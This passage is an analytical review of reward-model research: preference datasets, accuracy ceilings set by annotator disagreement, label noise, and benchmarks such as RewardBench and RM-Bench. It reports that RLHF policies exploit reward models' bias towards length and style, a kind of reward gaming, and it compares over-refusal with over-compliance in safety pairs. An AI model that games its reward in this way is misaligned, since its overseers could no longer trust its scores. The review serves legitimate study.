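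Other developers mixed SHP with different data. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists a reward model with 13 billion parameters trained on SHP, HH, OpenAI's summary comparisons and UltraFeedback, a set of machine-labelled preferences. It ranked 96.4% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 55.0% of the safety pairs. One can't tell what the Reddit votes contributed without a version trained on the same mixture minus SHP.

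Dong and colleagues also compared a scalar reward model with a pairwise model that, like SteamSHP, reads two answers and writes A or B to pick the better one. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same broad collection of open data. The scalar model scored 99.4% on ordinary chat and 86.4% on reasoning, while the pairwise model scored 98.3% and 94.7%. Processing both answers together seems to help most when one of them contains an error.

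### From Reddit to other preferences

Stanford warns that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on cooking posts and then judges advice about cars. SteamSHP's result on HH is not evidence of transfer, because SteamSHP was trained partly on HH.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether forum votes help to predict preferences about chatbots, though it uses new data instead of SHP. It trains separate scalar reward models with 7 billion parameters on Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, using 800,000 pairs from each, and another on StackExchange's mathematics forum alone. The first column below gives accuracy on people's choices in Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The second gives accuracy on questions with answers that a program can check.

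| Source of the votes | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

The model trained on Reddit votes was only five points better than chance at predicting what Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred. This result may understate what SHP can do. Wang and colleagues describe picking two answers with different vote totals, but give no rule about which was posted first, so early answers may have won too often. They also don't mention limiting the data to forums where people want helpful answers, which Stanford did.

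The mathematics result is harder to reconcile with Stanford's warning about unrelated forums. A model trained only on votes on mathematical answers predicted general preferences as well as one trained on all of StackExchange. It used a larger network and about 17 times as many pairs as SHP's cooking forum provides. The poor transfer that Stanford found may therefore be due more to the amount of data than to the change of subject. SHP-2, which the Stanford team released in July 2023, would allow a fairer test because it has 4.8 million preferences from 70 Reddit forums and 59 StackExchange sites, with posting times for both.

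## Disagreement between people and the limit it puts on accuracy

SteamSHP predicts Reddit users' preferences correctly 72% of the time, and Anthropic's final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 67% to 74% of pairs. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a model that picks one answer can't agree with both sides. These results would be mediocre if every pair had one right answer, but disagreement lowers the highest pairwise accuracy any model could reach. Researchers can estimate this accuracy ceiling from how often two people choose the same answer.

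### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the first of two answers, and that the test label is the choice of one person drawn at random. Two people agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best a model can do is pick the more popular answer, which gives

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

If 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time. A reward model can match a randomly chosen person's preference at most 80% of the time, which it does by ranking the first answer higher.

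Write a for the agreement on a pair and m for its ceiling. Some algebra gives

2a − 1 = (2m − 1)², and so m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a single pair, agreement therefore fixes the ceiling exactly. For a whole test set with average agreement A, it gives only a range:

A ≤ average ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because m is never smaller than a, and the two are equal only when people are unanimous or evenly split. The upper limit holds because the square root is concave, so the average ceiling is highest when every pair divides people in the same proportion.

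If two people agree on 75% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against one person's labels is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if every pair divides them 85 to 15. Four labels per pair would help narrow this range, because four people would split two against two on 19% of pairs in the first case and 9% in the second. Three labels wouldn't help, because with two options the agreement rate already determines how often three people are unanimous.

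The derivation assumes that annotators choose independently and come from one population. Reddit voters don't choose independently, since they can see the scores from earlier votes. The derivation also assumes that each test label comes from one person, and that the model has no information about who that person is. A majority vote is easier to predict than an individual's choice. If 80% of people prefer an answer, a majority of a five-person panel will favour it 94% of the time.

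### Matching people better than they match one another

In the 80–20 example, the best model agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time. The model doesn't need better judgement to agree more often, because it always gives the majority view, whereas a random person holds the minority view 20% of the time.

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree, though researchers sometimes treat that rate as the ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound and concludes that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap. But the ceiling could be as high as 83% for predicting one expert's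 choice and 92% for predicting the majority of three. *TripScore* (2025), which has people compare travel plans, calculates a ceiling of 84% from a similar agreement rate, 71.7%, by assuming that all comparisons are equally hard, which gives the highest possible ceiling.

Having few annotators can also distort the estimate. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five judges per pair, sets a ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of judges who sided with the panel's majority. Each judge's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people choosing at random would average 69% by this method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a similar bias in estimates of how much people disagree about the emotion in a text.

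### What the agreement rates allow

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's summary comparisons and 73% for InstructGPT's data. The formula converts these rates into ranges.

| Data | Agreement | Ceiling for one person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 76% | 76% to 86% |
| InstructGPT | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| Research reports | 71% | 71% to 83% |
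| Anthropic's HH | 63%, between two groups | At least 63% |

OpenAssistant's reward models ranked about 72% of the summary pairs correctly, which is below even the lower limit. If their test pairs were typical, disagreement between people doesn't explain all of the models' errors.

The HH figure needs separate treatment because Anthropic's researchers were checking crowdworkers' labels, so it compares two different groups. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, derive a formula for agreement between an annotator and an expert that covers this case. If a share p of crowdworkers and a share q of researchers prefer the first answer, and everyone judges carefully,

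agreement = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

When p and q are equal, this formula is the same as the earlier one. Suppose that in every pair, 90% of crowdworkers and 66% of researchers prefer the same answer. A crowdworker and a researcher then agree 63% of the time, although a model could predict the crowdworkers' choices with 90% accuracy.

The 63% is still a lower limit on the best possible model's accuracy, because that model must do at least as well as the researchers did. An upper limit can't be calculated from it, because the labels didn't all come from one group. If they had, the upper limit would have been 75%, and the 74% that Anthropic's model reached on its easiest tranche would have been close to the maximum. The 63% is therefore only weak evidence that HH is a hard dataset to predict.

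### Audits of the HH labels

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose the better answer in about 76,000 training pairs from HH, roughly half the dataset. They ran each pair four times and accepted a verdict if at least three choices matched. GPT-4's verdict matched the crowdworker's choice on 51,714 pairs and differed on 20,938, which is 29% of the pairs with a verdict. Another 2,368 pairs split two to two. The few remaining pairs had identical answers, an empty answer or a toxic chosen answer.

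On the helpfulness test pairs, GPT-4's choice differed from the human label for 24% of pairs in the base tranche, 32% in the rejection-sampling tranche and 45% in the online tranche. Anthropic's own reward model was also most accurate on the base tranche and least accurate on the online tranche.

The 29% is not an error rate, because the prompt told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the crowdworkers judged one quality at a time. The prompt also always listed the chosen answer first, so any position bias in GPT-4 would shift the result. Running GPT-4 four times measures only its own consistency, so the small number of tied pairs does not mean that people would rarely be divided.

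In a second audit, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which answer in each harmlessness pair better followed each of 21 written principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. In many pairs, at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. The crowdworkers had chosen against this consensus in 28.9% of these pairs.

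Buyl and colleagues tested two reward models fine-tuned on the same data. These models went against the consensus of the principles less often than their training labels did, in 21.8% and 22.9% of cases, and OpenAssistant's model did so in 21.0%. One would expect this if training averages out individual workers' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, though, because GPT-4o's judgements define the consensus and the crowdworkers had never been given these principles.

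### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Shen and colleagues reversed some of the labels in four datasets to test how much bad labels affect reward models. With 30% of labels reversed, models trained on HH kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy, and models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95%. They conclude that all four datasets are fairly robust to noise.

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because random guessing already gets 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of 55%, while guessing would keep 71%. The HH results are therefore less reassuring than those for UltraFeedback.

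Random reversals do limited damage because they leave the majority in place. Reversing a share f of the labels changes the share who appear to prefer the first answer from p to

½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

When 30% of labels are reversed (f = 0.3), an 80–20 split becomes 62–38. The same answer still wins, but by less, so a model needs more data to find it and should end up with smaller score margins. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they reversed more labels. On UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models had been overconfident before.

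Reversed labels in a test set can't average out in this way. If a model is right on 80% of pairs and someone reverses a random 10% of the test labels, its measured accuracy falls to 74%. A dataset can therefore be good enough for training a model but still give a poor measure of its accuracy.

The experiments also don't cover mistakes that most annotators share. If most crowdworkers prefer answers with invented links, collecting more labels from them will only confirm that preference, and a model that learns it can reach the accuracy ceiling.

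### Mistakes and tastes

If people split 80–20 between two responses, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach falls by the same amount whether a fifth of them have a different taste or everyone picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time. However, careful annotation can remove mistakes but not differences of taste.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

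A pair counts towards the 39% if just one of its four annotators dissents, so the figure makes disagreement sound worse than it is. If 88% of people preferred the same answer in each pair, and there were no ties, 40% of groups of four would still contain a disagreement. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in only 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. These were the most common:

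| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One disputed request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer was a self-introduction as a server and the other was a command prompt, both of which reflect reasonable readings of the request.

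Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their table supports the claim about preferences better than the claim about annotation errors. Its error category covers mistakes in the answers, and it has no category for annotators who misread or hurried. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even when the dissenting annotator voted by mistake.

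Giving the same person the same pair twice is a more direct check. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator as judging a share η of pairs carefully and choosing at random on the rest. If careful judgements never change, the two choices match with probability (1 + η)/2, so someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 90% of their choices. Unlike comparison with an expert, this check doesn't depend on whether other people share the annotator's taste. On three of the study's four datasets, the expert comparison would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell careful work from careless work.

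In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in two existing datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated two nearly identical items, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points.

In 44 of these conflicts, the prompt and reply were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of them to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, such as two different ratings of a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. These counts cover only ratings already known to conflict, so they don't show that most ratings lack a settled opinion behind them.

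In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Nobody saw the same prompt twice, but three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. On those pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

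Annotators' inconsistency does not seem to be pure noise, which averaging over many people would remove. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the measure itself, since a person who rates everything near 100 will always look consistent.

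Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve reward models. Choices between two answers may be more consistent than ratings, because someone who rates more generously one day than another can still rank the answers in the same order.

Some disagreement comes from annotators interpreting the criteria differently, rather than from error or taste. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent in their own judgements, so asking them to judge the same responses again won't reveal the problem, but clearer instructions might fix it.

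### One score for everyone

The case for a single score is that a chatbot often has no information about who is asking, and choosing the majority's favourite then satisfies the most people. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a short answer satisfies 60%, while choosing at random satisfies half. Many pairs of answers also involve no serious dispute, because one answer is wrong or evasive, and users can state their wishes in the prompt.

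The objection is that a 60–40 preference in the data becomes a near certainty in the output. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, best-of-n returns the short answer whenever it scores highest, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy the same way, so users who want detail almost never get it. Comparisons also don't record how much people care, so sixty people who slightly prefer the short answer outvote forty who find it useless. And the majority among annotators may not be the majority among users, especially in a dataset with as few regular annotators as HH.

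A reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether the same people disagree with the majority each time. Suppose that 20% of people disagree with the majority on every pair, and the model always picks the majority's choice. Its accuracy against individual judgements is 80% whoever the dissenters are. If they are a different 20% each time, each person gets the answer they prefer about 80% of the time, but if they are always the same people, a fifth of users never get the answer they prefer.

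### Stated and unstated tastes

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models respond to a stylistic preference that the prompt makes clear. Each of its 1,097 test items has four answers that differ in style, such as formality, length and technical level. Language models wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

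A reward model that ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt would get exactly half of the pairs and a quarter of the top picks right. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of pairs and 49.2% of top picks right. A single score can therefore adapt to different tastes when the prompt states them, but not reliably. The Skywork model gave the same complete ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time. A generative judge with 235 billion parameters was about as accurate, but its ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time.

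Language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure disagreement between real people. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people would pick the intended answer.

A user's taste is harder to account for when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, built from real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from an answer. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's wishes and another to avoid them. In the main test, the reward models saw only the question and the two answers.

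| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B (scalar) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's wishes | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the results above 50% to an overlap between personal and general preferences. For example, one user wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people in the same position would also find useful. This gives some support for designing around an average user, but the pairs exaggerate the overlap. Human raters scored the chosen answers between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6, so the answers also differed in general quality. Simple classifiers that saw only features of style, such as the frequencies of common function words, reached 61%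 to 65% accuracy.

The last row shows how much a judge can gain from knowing whose preference it is predicting. The ceiling derived earlier doesn't apply to such a judge. However, Gemini wrote the answers to satisfy or avoid the same wishes it later used to judge them, so real users would be harder to predict.

Reward models also have difficulty inferring a user's wishes. Adding a user's past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely wishes reversed the loss and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without the history. Each user contributes only one question to the benchmark, so it can't show whether the rankings repeatedly go against the same people's preferences.

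### Predicting a spread of opinions

A scalar model can represent disagreement only as a small score margin. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a calibrated Bradley-Terry model should score it about 0.4 higher. The same margin would also fit two answers that everybody finds almost equally good.

In practice, the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is not especially small when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, averaged over annotators. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Generative judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs that people agreed on and 73.8% of the disputed ones.

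In one alternative design, the model predicts a distribution for each answer, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. The area between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the predicted share of annotators who will call the pair a tie, the areas between 0.5 and 1.5 on either side of zero give the shares with a slight preference, and the tails give the shares with a strong preference. Training brings these predicted shares close to the actual ones. A pair is probably divisive if the two means are close together and the variances are large.

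A second design predicts how many annotators will choose each rating from 1 to 5 for an answer. It treats the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested these models on 500 pairs from each dataset. The table shows each model's pairwise accuracy and its ROC AUC for telling strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
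|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training the Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's label, rather than on the majority vote, didn't help it identify disputed pairs. The mean-and-variance model identified some of them without losing accuracy, so two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they predict disagreement. Its AUC is still low, meaning that a strongly disputed pair gets a higher divisiveness score than an agreed one only about six times in ten.

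Zhang and colleagues applied the ratings model to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' answers to real users' requests, and read the 50 prompts it scored as most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request that others refused. WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases, so a chatbot that refuses whenever a sizeable minority of users would want it to will lose points on such prompts.

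## Length, style and the shared benchmarks built to test for more

A held-out split comes from the same annotators, kinds of prompts and chatbots as the training data. Any pattern that helps predict the labels in one will therefore help in the other, even if it has nothing to do with quality. If annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a program that only counted words would get 60% on the held-out split. Accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a model that got the same score by learning something about the content.

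### Rewards for length

Researchers had noticed since 2020 that language models write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the increase in reward came from the extra length. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The datasets were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD, which has synthetic preferences on prompts from Anthropic's HH data.

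To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Answers in the same bin have nearly the same length, so length explains almost none of any reward increase within a bin.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
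| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Increase in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the increase not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because answers more than doubled in length, and few of the new ones fell into the same length bins as the old ones. The stronger penalty kept the average down to 120 tokens, which makes 15% the better estimate. StackExchange answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

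Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and used a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD. Language models prompted to imitate human judges compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Policies trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64% of these comparisons, respectively, while those trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Each test had 500 prompts, so the differences between the two methods are within sampling error.

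On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. This suggests that the simulated judges were not simply favouring long answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty explains the gap. The penalty is high for repetitive padding, which is unlike anything the starting model writes, so it may push the policy towards adding description instead. If so, some of the improvement usually credited to the reward model comes from the rest of the training procedure.

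The reward models were the main source of the length bias. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It fell from 70% to 61.9% on StackExchange and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. Balancing may have left less data to train on, so length may not explain the whole drop. A form of data augmentation worked better. It cut the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 with an accuracy of 62.5%, so the model could predict the labels while relying less on length.

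None of these experiments used the labels in HH or SHP, though StackExchange votes are similar to Reddit's. The best evidence for HH is Oprea and Bâra's finding that adding length and three other simple features improved predictions considerably.

A longer answer can be better because it may contain more information. Removing the correlation between length and reward doesn't show whether a model recognises good answers. Testing that requires pairs in which one answer is better for a reason someone can check.

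### Pairs with a checkable difference

RewardBench was the first widely used collection of such pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). They built it because disagreement between annotators limited accuracy on older test sets to between 60% and 70%, and newer preference collections such as UltraFeedback had no test sets. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories.

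| Category | Pairs | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chatbot's reply | A much weaker chatbot's reply |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Reads well but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | Code with a bug, or a solution with an error |

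The team checked the chat pairs by hand and threw out those in which both answers were wrong. One discarded pair offered two recipes for chocolate chip cookies, the weaker of which called for 16 chocolate chips. About 10% of the pairs from one source, MT-Bench, failed the check. Checkers were told not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the test artificially easy. For most of Chat Hard, the team relied on LLMBar, an earlier benchmark whose pairs had been written or filtered to fool language models acting as judges.

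Manual checking missed some errors. In one accepted pair printed in the paper, the user asks how many times the word "Amazon" appears in a paragraph. The chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one, but the word appears seven times.

A fifth category reuses the older test sets: Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the HHH evaluation, part of SHP and OpenAI's summary comparisons. It counts half as much as the others towards the overall score because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined.

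| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, second version | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 54.3 |
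| SteamSHP-XL | 85.5 | 36.8 | 29.0 | 38.4 | 65.0 | 49.4 |

SteamSHP-XL scored slightly below chance overall. On the SHP pairs it scored 79.6%, well above the 72.8% on Stanford's own test, because Lambert and colleagues kept only pairs with clearer differences in votes. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs it scored 63.3%, against 73.1% in Stanford's test, probably because RewardBench includes the later tranches of HH, in which both answers are better and the choice is harder. It scored 29.0% on safety because its training data covered only helpfulness and did not train it to prefer refusals.

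UltraRM-13B shows the same tendency, preferring the refusal in only 18% of the pairs with a dangerous request but the helpful answer in 94.8% of the pairs where the request merely sounded dangerous. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat erred in the other direction, preferring the refusal in 93% of the first kind of pair and the helpful answer in only 41.6% of the second. Averaging the results for the two kinds of request would make both models look mediocre and hide that each fails on a different kind.

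Tulu 2 DPO 70B is a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy still implies a score for each answer, equal to β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt, where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities after and before DPO and β sets the scale. Using this score to rank answers, Tulu did well in all four new categories but got 51.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 45.4% on SHP. SteamSHP-XL had nearly the opposite results, so the new categories and the old test sets evidently measure different abilities.

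The best score was 89.0 when the paper appeared. Later models passed 90%, helped by better selection of training data. Malik and colleagues describe one such selection, the Skywork preference mix, as 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets to produce models that score very highly on benchmarks.

### Shortcuts that remained

Lambert and colleagues knew about the length problem and write that they designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. In one subset of the chat pairs, the chosen answers come from Llama 2 Chat 70B and average 1,790 characters, while the rejected ones come from the weaker Guanaco 13B and average 1,774. More than ten models scored above 90% on this subset, so they must have used something besides length.

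The older reward models did much worse on the subset with equal lengths. OpenAssistant's model scored 41.1% on it, compared with 99.0% and 96.8% on the two other subsets from the same source, in which the rejected answers come from older chatbots that tend to write briefly. SteamSHP-XL scored 69.5%, compared with 93.0% and 98.9%. The subsets also differ in which chatbots they compare, but a drop of more than 50 points is hard to explain without length.

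The maths pairs contain a different cue. Their chosen answers are reference solutions, while the rejected ones were generated by a version of GPT-4. OpenAssistant's model got 4.3% of them right. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was responding to a consistent difference between the two kinds of text and scoring the wrong kind higher. Another model trained on HH scored 10.7%. A model with the opposite preference could have scored above 90% without being any better at mathematics. The paper acknowledges that formats in the reasoning category may reveal which answer is the chosen one, and these results suggest that they do.

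*RM-Bench* (2024) separates the effects of style and correctness by varying both for each of its about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected one gives nine pairs. The styles match in three pairs ("normal"), the chosen answer is more elaborate in three ("easy"), and the chosen answer is plainer in three ("hard").

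Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for being correct and a fixed bonus for each step up in style. Its results then depend on the size of the bonus:

| Bonus for each step up in style | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Any bonus, but no points for correctness | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

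The model in the third row always ranks the correct answer higher when the two answers match in style, but never does when style favours the wrong answer. An average of 67% would not show this.

*RM-Bench* reports results for nearly 40 reward models, and even the best scored close to chance on the hard pairs. A score near 50% on those pairs could mean either that the model cannot tell the answers apart or that it detects the error but formatting outweighs it about half the time. Only the gap between accuracy on hard pairs and accuracy on normal pairs can distinguish these explanations. The paper attributes the low scores to style and calls for reward models that are less influenced by it.

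*reWordBench* (2025) rewords pairs from RewardBench without changing the answers' content, for example by paraphrasing or adding typos, so the better answer should stay the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a more robust training method, describes three families of edits. One targets the code, maths and safety pairs, where some artefact of the format might be helping the model. Small edits caused large drops in accuracy, and every top model on RewardBench proved brittle.

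Sensitivity to phrasing is a different failure from a bias towards length. A reward model can be unbiased on average and still change its verdict when someone rephrases a sentence. This matters in reinforcement learning because training samples many phrasings and reinforces those that score well. Regularising the reward models during training made them more consistent. It also led to better answers when the models were used to select outputs or train a policy, though language models judged that improvement. Language models also wrote the paraphrases, with only small manual checks that the meaning was unchanged, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

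Reward models also slightly favour text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's answers a little higher than the other groups did. The comparison between groups was needed because one chatbot's answers may simply be better. A benchmark whose chosen answers all came from Llama would therefore favour reward models built on Llama.

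### More situations, with GPT-4 as the annotator

RewardBench covers few of the things people do with chatbots. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 requests, mainly from WildChat, a record of real conversations, and sorted them into 49 scenarios. Thirty-seven scenarios test helpfulness, in tasks such as translation, role play and summarising, and 12 test harmlessness, in areas such as privacy, hate and self-harm. Fourteen chatbots wrote the answers.

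GPT-4 supplied the preferences by first listing up to five features that a good answer to each request should have, then grading each answer from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Two answers with different grades form a pair, unless the gap is 2.5 or more, which would make the choice too easy. On harmful requests, an answer can be preferred for being more useful if it is no less safe. For example, when a request asks for someone's private information, an answer that declines and offers suitable guidance scores higher than one that only declines.

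The researchers had three students judge a random sample of 200 pairs. They did the same with pairs from RewardBench.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Students agree with one another | 70% | 86% |
| Students agree with RMB's labels | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Students agree with RewardBench's labels | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| Best scalar model on RMB's pairs | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| Best generative judge on RMB's pairs | 83.8% | 81.4% |

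The formula for the accuracy ceiling implies that, with 70% agreement on helpfulness, no model could match one student's choices more than 82% of the time. With 86% agreement on harmlessness, the limit is between 86% and 92%. GPT-4's labels are well within the possible range for helpfulness. On harmlessness, they match a student less often than another student does, so they probably differ from people's judgements there. However, the sample is small, and before choosing, the students saw GPT-4's list of features plus five more from Claude 3 Opus, which may have brought their judgements closer to GPT-4's.

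The last two rows show a bigger problem. A student taking the test would score about 75% on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, and the best models score higher on both. Above those levels, a higher score means agreeing with GPT-4, which supplied the labels, more than people do, and that isn't obviously an improvement. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, came first overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness, so the labels don't simply favour OpenAI's models.

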